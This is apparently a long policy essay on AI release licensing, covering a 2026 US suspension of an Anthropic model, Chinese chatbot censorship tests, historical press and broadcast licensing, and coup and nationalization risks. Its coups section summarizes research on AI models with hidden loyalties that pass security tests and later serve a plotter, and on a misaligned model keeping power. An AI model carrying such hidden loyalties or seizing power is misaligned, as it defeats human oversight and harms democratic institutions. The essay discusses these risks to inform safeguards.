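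In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball (2026) worries more about the absence of rules. He imagines a country without drug regulation in which a company releases a cancer drug, a few patients end up in the hospital, and the government suddenly bans the drug indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether officials want the company to cure this side effect, cure all side effects, or apologize. Ball complains that the Anthropic dispute left him with "no actual policy to criticize". His analogy is a little unfair to Anthropic, because the company in his story skips a voluntary government review, while Anthropic says the US government spent weeks helping to test Fable's safeguards before launch.

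Transformer, a publication about AI policy, reaches a similar conclusion, though it accepts that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight. It calls the new arrangement the worst version of licensing because officials acted after release and without an agreed threshold. Anthropic takes much the same view of its own case, and wants the government to be able to block unsafe models under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

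Defenders of the intervention point to the hacking risk. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by the export lawyer Loveless, sets out the government's case as one of its two readings. On this reading, export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and a frontier model is the sort of product with both civilian and military uses that they exist to govern. Mayer Brown doubts the legal basis but sees public evidence for the fear that foreign military intelligence services could misuse such models. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 outperforms all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws. If a credible partner reports that someone can get past the safeguards on the same underlying model, officials may reasonably stop access first and investigate afterwards, because they can restore access later but can't undo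 an attack.

This is a good argument for a short emergency power. It is a weaker defense of the ban on Fable if Anthropic is right that other public models could do everything in Amazon's report. Removing one of several equally capable tools would have done little to stop attackers, and the many defenders who used Fable lost it for more than two weeks.

It is also unclear how much the administration's hostility to Anthropic mattered. The Pentagon was already fighting the company in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the ban. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities. But Sacks wanted Fable back quickly, and within two weeks the White House had slowed down OpenAI as well. Concern about hacking would explain the treatment of both companies. Hostility could still explain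 why OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic had to withdraw a model that customers were already using, though Sacks says officials first made a request of Anthropic too.

### An argument against licensing, or for a law?

The episode gives critics of licensing their best evidence that an approval body can give in to politicians. Officials who could stop a release worked directly under the president, applied standards that the public couldn't read, and said different things about what would satisfy them. Nobody has shown that they used this power corruptly. But a developer that watched this would have good reason to avoid offending the administration, even on matters unrelated to safety.

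There is much less evidence that incumbents captured the process. Amazon's report set off the ban, and Amazon competes with Anthropic in some markets, but it is also a major investor in Anthropic and stood to lose from the ban. The selective preview of the framework is more troubling, because only large companies learned the rules from it.

The other premises get weaker support. No developer stopped building frontier models because of these events, although the risk of a sudden ban could discourage new developers. About 20 organizations had GPT-5.6 almost two weeks before everyone else. That could matter a great deal to a company defending its network, but it falls far short of the permanent division that Howard feared. The episode shows only that a president has a tool someone could misuse, which is limited support for the premise about abuse on the scale of a coup or authoritarian rule.

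All of this happened without a licensing law, so it is hard to use as evidence against passing one. Officials still intervened in release decisions by using a statute written for exports, and the developer had fewer protections than an ordinary license applicant would expect. A licensing law could require published standards, a deadline for each decision, written reasons and a right of appeal, each of which would have helped Anthropic in June.

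Critics reasonably answer that export control is also a system of licensing by law, with statutes, regulations and decades of practice behind it, and the administration still used it to issue an unexpected order. A law on frontier AI would probably contain its own broad exception for national security. It would also make the government's role permanent, whereas an informal arrangement could lapse under a president who didn't want it.

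A new law would not automatically remove the old powers either. If Congress created an independent licensing body and that body approved a model after careful tests, Commerce could still send the developer an is-informed letter the next day. Conner's proposal would require disclosure and court review for any attempt to restrict a model, whichever legal authority the government used. Without such a provision, a developer that met every condition of its license would still have to worry that the government might restrict its model because the president was angry with it.

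## How licenses have been used to control speech

A developer that depends on officials for approval has reason to care what its model writes about them. License conditions for books, television channels and chatbots can restrict what people read and hear. China has attached political conditions to chatbots since 2023. England did the same with books until 1695, and American officials have repeatedly tried to use broadcast licenses against their critics, most recently in 2026.

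### How a permit controls content

Officials can list forbidden content in the rules. They can also set a vague condition, such as serving "the public interest", and let license holders guess what would offend them. Vague rules take officials little effort to enforce because license holders mostly censor themselves.

Suppose a late-night joke earns a television network $10,000 in advertising, and its station licenses are worth $1 billion. A network that cares only about money should cut the joke if it raises the chance of losing the licenses by more than one in 100,000. A developer faces the same calculation when officials ask it to delay a model, but a single joke or chatbot answer is worth so little that even a remote threat is enough to suppress it. Real networks still joke about presidents because they also care about their independence and their audience.

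When a government punishes speech after publication, a prosecutor has to persuade a court that particular words broke the law, and by then the public can usually read them. Under licensing, the applicant has to persuade an official before publishing, and if the official refuses, the public doesn't see the work. Self-censorship also leaves few records, so a regulator that has never refused a license may be tolerant or may have frightened everyone into compliance.

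### China's generative AI filings

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. As Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Article 4 requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires a service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), before opening to the public. Chinese law calls this a filing, but it is in effect a license for release. The measures don't cover models that a company uses only for research or offers only abroad.

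Chinese officials test models from both startups and large companies by asking them questions about politics and President Xi Jinping, according to Euronews (2024). Companies also had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would decline to answer. About half of the questions to be declined concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024).

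The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, describes the tests. It lists 31 risks. Subversion comes first, but the list also includes terrorism, sex discrimination, invasion of privacy and theft of trade secrets. A developer should keep at least 2,000 questions covering all the risks and update the set every month. Testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be free of the listed risks.

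Two further sets, of at least 500 questions each, test which questions the model refuses. It must refuse at least 95% of the questions in the first set and no more than 5% in the second. If testers draw the minimum of 300 questions from each set, the model may answer at most 15 that it should have refused. The second set has to cover China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a general-purpose chatbot has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way and can't pass by avoiding politics altogether.

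These test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", and the standard's American translators doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive industry. But Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance* relays a *Wall Street Journal* account of actual tests with the same 2,000 questions and 95% refusal rate. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, so some of the companies taking the test also helped write it.

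Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question in up to 100 separate conversations. When they asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the five American models refused more than 3% of the time. Some answers were worse than a refusal because they were false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

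Chinese training data could explain part of the gap, since censors have already removed so much from the Chinese internet. But the language of the question mattered much less than where the model came from, and the gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions. The version of ChatGLM tested, which refused least among the Chinese models, was released before the 2023 measures, though its academic origins may also have made it more open. Pan and Xu caution that their study can't prove the regulations caused the refusals. They did find signs that companies avoid more topics than the rules require. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

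None of this has visibly reduced the number of services. In a notice of November 20, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China counted 1,245 generative AI services that had completed the filing by the end of October. Another 955 applications, which use models that have already been filed, had registered with local offices. Filings have risen every year, from 238 in 2024 to 446 in 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026) and 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

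These figures count services, and one company can file several. In the first half of 2026, 55,000 companies were also founded, up 28% on a year earlier (MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*). Most are surely far from the frontier, but Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax all train their own large models. Users are more concentrated than developers. ByteDance's chatbot Doubao had over 382 million monthly users in the first half of the year, which the Beijing Municipal Government called an "overwhelmingly leading position".

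Nobody knows how many developers China would have without the filing requirement. The lighter procedure for applications may encourage small companies to build on a big company's model instead of training their own. China also began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, which protected domestic developers from a strong competitor. Still, China is good evidence that political control doesn't require a concentrated market, because many companies compete hard there and all of them have to satisfy the same censor.

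### English printers before 1695

The English government kept the number of printers small so that it could watch them. In 1557 the Crown chartered the Stationers' Company, a London guild of printers and booksellers, and allowed almost nobody outside it to print. In return for this monopoly, the guild searched workshops and seized illegal books. A 1637 decree limited London to about twenty master printers and required official approval for every book. Sam Altman made a similar argument in 2023, when he told senators that fewer companies at the frontier of AI would be easier to watch.

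The system collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced it, and pamphlets multiplied. The Stationers petitioned to restore it, complaining about dangerous books and about competitors who reprinted titles that their members owned. Parliament, now fighting a civil war against the king, also wanted control. This was the kind of coalition between moralists and bootleggers that Yandle described. Parliament's Licensing Order of June 1643 required approval and an entry in the Stationers' register before anyone could print a book, and again gave the guild power to search for illegal presses.

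John Milton attacked Parliament's licensing order in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet he published without a license. He argued that readers learn to recognize truth by meeting it alongside error. He doubted that licensing would work, because bad ideas also spread through conversation, songs and books already in print. He expected the licensers to be poor judges, since reading manuscripts all day was a job no able person would want for long. He suspected that booksellers who wanted their monopoly back had misled Parliament.

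Milton opposed licensing but accepted other controls on the press. He would not have tolerated Catholic works, and he accepted that the authorities could burn a harmful book and punish those responsible after publication. He also approved of an earlier order that required a book to carry a registered name, usually the printer's. In modern terms, he preferred registration and liability to licensing. Although he is the most famous opponent of press licensing, he took on the job of licensing a government newspaper in 1651, when his own side was in power.

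Parliament ignored the pamphlet, and after the monarchy returned, an act of 1662 restored licensing and the limit on printers. The act expired in 1695 because the House of Commons refused to renew it. In its stated reasons, which drew on the philosopher John Locke's criticisms, the House objected mostly to the act's effects on trade, including the Stationers' monopoly, the fees, and customs delays for imported books. It hardly mentioned freedom of opinion. Printers soon set up in provincial towns, and London got its first daily newspaper in 1702. The government still prosecuted its critics for seditious libel, and from 1712 it taxed newspapers, but it could no longer stop a book by withholding approval.

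A seventeenth-century licenser had to read each manuscript himself, so limiting the number of presses saved him a lot of work. The Cyberspace Administration of China can automatically run the same thousand questions on every new chatbot, which may be why China can supervise so many services without first reducing their number.

### American broadcasters

American law protects newspapers' speech more strongly than broadcasters'. Radio stations drowned each other out in the 1920s, so Congress required broadcasters to get a license and serve the public interest. The law forbade censorship, but a regulator could hardly judge the public interest without considering what a station broadcast. The Supreme Court allowed regulators to consider content in 1943 and again in 1969, because there were more would-be broadcasters than frequencies. In the 1969 case, *Red Lion*, it let the Federal Communications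 Commission (FCC) require stations to give people attacked on air a chance to reply. Five years later it struck down a similar rule for newspapers.

In 1931, the Supreme Court threw out an order that stopped a Minneapolis newspaper, which had attacked local officials in openly antisemitic articles, from publishing. But that same year, the Federal Radio Commission, the FCC's predecessor, refused to renew the license of a Los Angeles station whose preacher had attacked officials, Catholics and Jews. An appeals court upheld the refusal.

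Presidents have since seen that licenses can be used to put pressure on the press. In a conversation recorded in September 1972, Richard Nixon predicted that the *Washington Post* would have trouble renewing its television licenses. The newspaper itself needed no license, so Nixon looked for leverage over its owner's television stations. Groups that included some of his supporters then challenged the licenses of the company's two Florida stations. The company kept both licenses, but it had to spend money defending them while the *Post* was reporting on Watergate.

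Officials can also use renewals to widen debate. In 1969 an appeals court overturned the license renewal of WLBT, a Mississippi station accused of suppressing coverage of the civil rights movement. That outcome, which many people would applaud, depended on the same power to judge a station's programs that Nixon hoped to exploit.

The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026) describes the latest dispute. In September 2025, Carr suggested that the FCC might act against ABC over late-night host Jimmy Kimmel's comments on the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk, and ABC suspended Kimmel's show for six days. In March 2026, Carr warned broadcasters about their coverage of the war with Iran and said they could still "correct course before their license renewals come up". On April 27, President Trump called for ABC to fire Kimmel over a joke about the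 first lady. The next day, the FCC ordered ABC's eight stations to apply for license renewal at least two years early.

The FCC had not demanded an early renewal in more than half a century. Carr said he was investigating discrimination in the diversity programs of Disney, ABC's owner, according to Bloomberg Law's *FCC's Carr Says ABC License Review Tied to Discrimination* (2026). But in July he said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a Trump speech live.

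The head of the National Association of Broadcasters said that the FCC's order for an early review of ABC's licenses was "creating uncertainty for all broadcasters" (Advanced Television, *Broadcasters worry ABC early licence review sets dangerous precedent*, 2026). ABC sued in August to block the review. Its lawyer told the court that the company had to wait for the FCC's decision with its "head on a guillotine" (CBS News, *ABC asks federal judge to block FCC's early license review*).

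On November 25, Judge Loren AliKhan halted the FCC's review of ABC's licenses while the case continues. She found that ABC would probably win, and that a threat to its licenses was enough to "chill a broadcaster of ordinary firmness", as quoted in Reason's *A federal judge blocks the FCC's review of ABC's licenses* (2026). The FCC says she is wrong on the facts and the law. The Associated Press' *Judge blocks FCC from early license review for ABC* (2026) reports that AliKhan refused a broader request to ban informal threats because ABC had not specified what those might be.

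The courts protected ABC, but almost seven months after the order. The ruling also came too late to affect the suspension of September 2025, when Carr had only hinted at action. Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, called the agency "a paper tiger" after the ruling. In March she had predicted that threats against licenses would fail in court, but said their chilling effect was "very real".

### What carries over to AI models

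Scarcity, the legal excuse for treating broadcasters differently from newspapers, doesn't apply to AI. Former FCC chairman Wheeler points out in his Brookings essay that free open-source models make AI algorithms far less scarce than airwaves. The chips and capital needed for frontier AI are scarce, but so are the printing plants needed for a national newspaper, and the Supreme Court didn't accept economic scarcity as a reason to regulate what newspapers print.

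AI developers could face more pressure than broadcasters. A station normally renews its license every eight years, while a frontier developer would need approval for a new model every few months.

Safety testing also resembles censorship in its methods. To check whether a chatbot will help someone make a pathogen, testers write dangerous questions and measure how often the model refuses them. The Chinese standard tests for subversion in the same way. An official who wanted to discourage criticism of the government would only have to add questions to the list, so the list needs outside scrutiny. The official could also use the monitoring that Smith proposes for the same purpose.

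In July 2025, President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that requires the language models federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, as the administration defines neutrality. A company can avoid that condition by not selling to the government, but it couldn't avoid the same condition if it were attached to a mandatory license.

Licenses for aircraft, drugs and reactors have seldom been used to control speech. Aviation officials have little reason to care about a manufacturer's politics, and they can't learn them by inspecting its aircraft. This suggests that the danger depends heavily on whether the licensed product carries speech, although there are exceptions. In the 1950s, Indiana made professional boxers and wrestlers swear that they were not communists before it licensed them. Nixon planned to punish a newspaper through the licenses of its television stations. An AI developer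 is exposed both through its product, which millions of people talk to about politics, and through its executives, who give speeches, fund campaigns and criticize officials.

Legislators could reduce the danger by limiting a license to a few capabilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and forbidding officials to consider anything else. That would be easier for AI than for television, because much of what a model does, such as operating a computer or finding software flaws, isn't commentary on public affairs. But the broadcasting law has banned censorship from the start, and that didn't prevent the order against ABC.

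Open weights make political conditions much harder to enforce. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots, with accounts set to New York and the language set to Chinese. All three followed Beijing's official line. When DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, the American company Perplexity took only a few weeks to retrain it to answer questions the original avoided, and published the result. A license that ruled out open weights for safety reasons would also prevent people from removing censorship this way.

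### Prior restraint and model releases

American courts call a government order that stops speech before it happens a "prior restraint" and presume it is unconstitutional. The idea comes from English law after 1695. In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press meant freedom from restraint before publication, though not from punishment afterward. The Supreme Court relied on him in the Minneapolis case of 1931. In 1971, the Court let newspapers go on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them.

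The presumption can be overcome. Several states once required a license to show a film, and in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court set conditions for such systems. The censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court, where the censor has to prove that the film is unprotected and the judge must rule promptly. In a 1988 case about newspaper racks on city sidewalks, the Court added that a licensing law is invalid if it leaves officials free to refuse a license for any reason. It reasoned that publishers would censor themselves even if officials never abused this power.

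A release license for AI would fail these tests if courts treated a model as speech and the licensing body had no deadline. Courts have not settled whether a model is speech, and the closest precedents concern software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel in California held that requiring an export license for encryption source code was a prior restraint, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that source code is protected. In 2001 a third court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law targeted what the program did.

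Model weights fit the third case best. They are billions of numbers that no person can read as an argument, and people publish them mainly so that others can run the model. A model's answers look much more like speech, and readers have a right to receive information even when its source has no rights. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

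The Constitution would therefore probably protect developers from some licensing rules but not others. Courts would almost certainly strike down a rule that a model must not criticize the president. There is a good chance they would uphold a narrow test for help with biological weapons, because it targets a dangerous function and judges tend to defer to the government on national security. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, although the government dropped the case after others published similar information.

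A license refusal would be hardest to challenge if an official disliked a model's politics but cited a technical reason. It is encouraging that ABC won the first round even though broadcasters have weaker protection than newspapers. But ABC had evidence because the president and the FCC chairman had said publicly what they wanted. A developer whose model failed a classified test would have much more trouble proving a political motive.

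## Whether fewer developers make a coup or nationalization easier

Critics of licensing expect a coup or nationalization to be easier if licensing leaves only a few developers. They fear that control of the strongest models could help someone take power, or help a legitimate government escape the limits on its power. This could happen through a coup, in which a small group seizes the state illegally. It could also begin with nationalization, in which the state takes control of the developers, perhaps lawfully, and whoever leads the state then commands their models.

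### Coups without soldiers

Nobody has ever seized a modern country alone. A plotter needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and these people can refuse. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but they gave up after three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI more capable than people at most tasks could remove a coup's need for human soldiers and officials. A very small group, or even one person, could then take over an established democracy.

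A president or general could openly replace personnel with AI systems that obey only him. A soldier may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI system will refuse reliably only if someone has trained it to. Having more developers does little to prevent this if the leader can buy from any company willing to supply such systems.

The head of an AI company could instead give a model a hidden loyalty, training it to behave normally until it could serve him. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass every security test and later carry out a coup. As AI does more of the work of building AI, a model with a hidden loyalty could also pass it on to its successors. More developers would help in this case, because their staff have the skill to expose a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model and a reason to look for one.

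The paper's remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people in a company or government might have models far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning, persuasion or hacking, and use them to gain power until they could stage a coup. Of the paper's risk factors, this one depends most directly on the number of developers, since nobody has exclusive access to a capability that several competitors also have.

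All this is a forecast. Armies and ministries still run on people, and the danger depends on how much of their work they hand over to AI. According to a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a plotter without human helpers would have to trust the AI, and few people would be left to control it. A misaligned model, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could then keep the power for itself. So people who mainly fear losing control of AI also have reason to worry about coups.

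Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, check their models for hidden loyalties, and share their strongest models with several outside parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A licensing body could require the checks for hidden loyalties and oversee the developers. But a government can buy from several suppliers only if licensing has left several in business.

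### The arithmetic of capture

Suppose a plotter tries to take over frontier developers by bribing staff, blackmailing an executive or planting an engineer. Each developer is a point of capture, an organization whose takeover gives control of a frontier model. For illustration, suppose the plotter has a probability p = 0.2 of capturing each developer, independently of the others.

Suppose a leader planning a coup has an independent chance p = 0.2 of getting each developer's help. If he needs all n developers, his chance of getting enough help is pⁿ, which is 0.04 for two developers and 0.0003 for five. If he needs only one, his chance is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.36 for two and 0.67 for five. Adding developers therefore lowers his chance if he needs all of them but raises it if he needs only one.

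Someone plotting a coup needs to control every developer if any one he misses could stop him. Another developer's model might detect his hacking or help the army defend itself. An army that buys from several suppliers could also keep using the systems he does not control. He needs only one developer if nobody else can respond in time, for example because its model is far ahead of the rest or helps with an attack that is much easier to launch than to stop. One is also enough if the army runs everything on that company's model, even if there are many other developers.

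Many real situations would lie in between. A plotter who needs any three of five developers has a chance of about 0.06.

These calculations assume that each takeover is independent, but a single presidential order could reach every developer at once. If the chance of such an order is q, a plotter who needs every developer succeeds with probability q + (1 − q)pⁿ. The table uses q = 0.05, which is also an invented figure.

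| Developers | Plotter needs all | One is enough | Needs all, with a 5% chance of a common order | One is enough, with a 5% chance of a common order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.088 | 0.392 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.67 | 0.050 | 0.689 |
| 10 | almost 0 | 0.89 | 0.050 | 0.898 |

Without a common order, going from two developers to five makes capturing all of them more than a hundred times less likely. With a common order, the same increase lowers the chance only from 0.088 to 0.050, and adding more developers cannot bring it below 0.05.

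Licensing could change q, the chance of a common order, as well as n, the number of developers. If it cut the number of developers from five to two, a plotter who needs all of them would gain 3.8 percentage points. If it left all five but doubled the chance of a common order to 10%, he would gain 5 points. A license may well be too cheap to drive out any frontier developer, as the entry model suggested, but it would still create an office that all of them must obey. On these numbers, critics should worry at least as much about who controls that office as about how many firms survive. A president can already put pressure on developers without licensing, so a law that limited what officials may demand could instead lower q.

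The value of p may also depend on the number of developers. Two large companies might protect themselves better than five smaller ones, but a plotter could also concentrate his efforts on them. If the plotter needs only one developer and p is 0.20 when there are two, p would have to fall to about 0.085 for five to be no more dangerous.

### One project instead of several

Forethought, the research group that published the coups paper, has also studied the extreme case. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

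A single project would have more resources than any of several competitors, and fewer outsiders would be able to recognize misconduct inside it. It would also have less reason to sell its best models, because it could keep them for itself without losing customers to a competitor. The project would probably work more closely with the government, since the president can involve himself more deeply in one project than in six.

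Designers could try to restore some of these checks by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by forbidding the project to lobby or invest in the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would last. A powerful project could persuade officials to drop them, whereas competitors limit a company without its consent.

The paper's best guess is that a single project would be worse because it would concentrate power, but it calls this very uncertain. It also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept the paper's whole analysis of power and still want a single project if it would be safer.

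The note is only indirect evidence about licensing, because licensing would leave several developers in place. One of its suggestions for governing several projects is to require a central body's approval before they train significantly more capable models, which would be a form of licensing. For people who mainly fear coups, licensing could therefore be a way to avoid a merger, because it would remove one of the arguments for merging.

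### Routes to nationalization

A government can take control of a developer without buying it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of others. It is much less clear whether the act could force a developer to change what its model will do or to drop conditions on its use. Presidents also can't seize companies just because there is an emergency. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled against him because no law authorized the seizure.

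A government can also gain control of a developer less visibly, through contracts. A developer that earns much of its income from the government may accept conditions it would refuse from anyone else, and over time it may come to work like a government department while its shareholders still own it.

The state can also buy shares. In August 2025, the US government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel in exchange for grants it had awarded but not yet paid. Two months earlier, it had obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president block certain decisions although the government doesn't own the company. A small stake with a veto may therefore give officials more power over an AI model's release than a large stake without one.

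A state project would concentrate development the most, because the government would build the models itself or merge existing developers. It could also share the project with allies, and Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty for this. But Forethought doesn't think national security makes a single project inevitable, since a government can also work with several companies through defense contracts and public-private partnerships. It also doesn't think rising costs must leave only one project, because if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to build, two projects could split the revenue and both make money.

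A government would find it easier to take over a few licensed developers than many. Officials would have fewer deals to negotiate, and would already know about the companies' staff, data centers and safety procedures from the license applications. Employees who objected would have fewer competitors to join, and customers would have fewer other models to switch to. But each company would probably be richer and better connected, which could make it harder to take over against its will.

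A government with many suppliers to choose from also has less need to nationalize any of them, because it can buy from another if one refuses its terms. If only one company has what the government needs, the government has to accept that company's conditions, do without, or use force. In its 2026 dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved quickly from negotiation to threats of force, even though it had other suppliers.

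### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for military users allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

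That fall, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of its models instead. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not foreseen how much AI would expand surveillance.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of sensitive military systems. Or he might treat its services as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide them without the restrictions.

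Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic didn't help during the changeover. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation told Amodei in an email about new contract language, "I think we are very close here."

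Anthropic filed cases in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for the company in a final judgment on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond the law it cited. That law concerns adversaries who might sabotage military systems, but the evidence showed that Anthropic could not alter, shut down or monitor a model after the Pentagon had put it to use.

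The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law, which dates from 2018. In April it refused to suspend the designation, citing the "active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation, two to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation.

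The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had already criticized the designation at a hearing in May (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision lets the government punish companies for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The request was still pending in November.

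The Pentagon's side has a serious argument about power, since voters elected the president, not Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that a military supplier creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. A company would have a great deal of power if an army needed its approval during a war. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and the Pentagon could have accepted. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose its suppliers, but she objected to the punishment that went beyond that choice.

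The dispute was about a contract, and nothing in the court's account suggests that anyone was planning a coup. But a plotter would want AI for surveillance of citizens and for weapons without human operators, so it matters whether developers can refuse to supply them. At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. (Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, told his employees that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".) This resembles the case in which one developer is enough, because a supplier's restriction stops the government only if every other capable supplier insists on it too. That is less likely when there are more suppliers.

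Competition also helped Anthropic. The company had enough other customers to keep going while it fought the government in court, and employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting the company. In a single national project, those employees would have been working for the organization they were criticizing.

Having a model that few others could match also helped the company, which officials had called a threat but couldn't easily do without. In April, a month after the designation, news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Claude Mythos Preview, presumably because no other company offered a model as good at hacking.

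The government did not need an AI licensing system to take any of these actions, or to impose export controls on Anthropic's models in June. With a licensing system, the administration could also have delayed Anthropic's next model, which would have hurt the company much more than losing a $200 million agreement. A court might have stepped in quickly, as Judge Lin did less than three weeks after Anthropic sued. But the Washington court was reluctant to second-guess the Pentagon on national security, and judges might defer in the same way to a licensing body that cited national security.

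### Theft and racing

Having fewer developers may make a coup easier in some ways, but having more creates other dangers. A thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, so the chance of a theft rises with the number of developers, unless each is much harder to rob. One developer losing control of a dangerous model may also be enough to cause a disaster, however careful the others are.

Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from, since it would have more money for security and probably government protection. But spies would try harder, and perhaps sooner, to infiltrate it. A project bigger than all the separate ones combined might also have more employees and buildings to protect. Governments could instead require strong security from every developer, which is one use of a license.

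Competition can also make developers careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which n teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

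Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All of them choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But if it wins, its AI is now likelier to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n on average. The gain and the cost balance when

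s = μ/(en),

so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

With μ and e both equal to 1, a lone team takes every precaution, two teams run a risk of 0.5, and five run a risk of 0.8. The risk grows with the number of teams because a team with many rivals will probably lose anyway, so it has less to fear from its own carelessness.

In this example, if every team can see how capable the others are, the risk rises to 0.67 with two teams and 0.83 with five. This result weakens the case that transparency between developers will calm the competition.

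More teams can also lower the risk if capability matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. If μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

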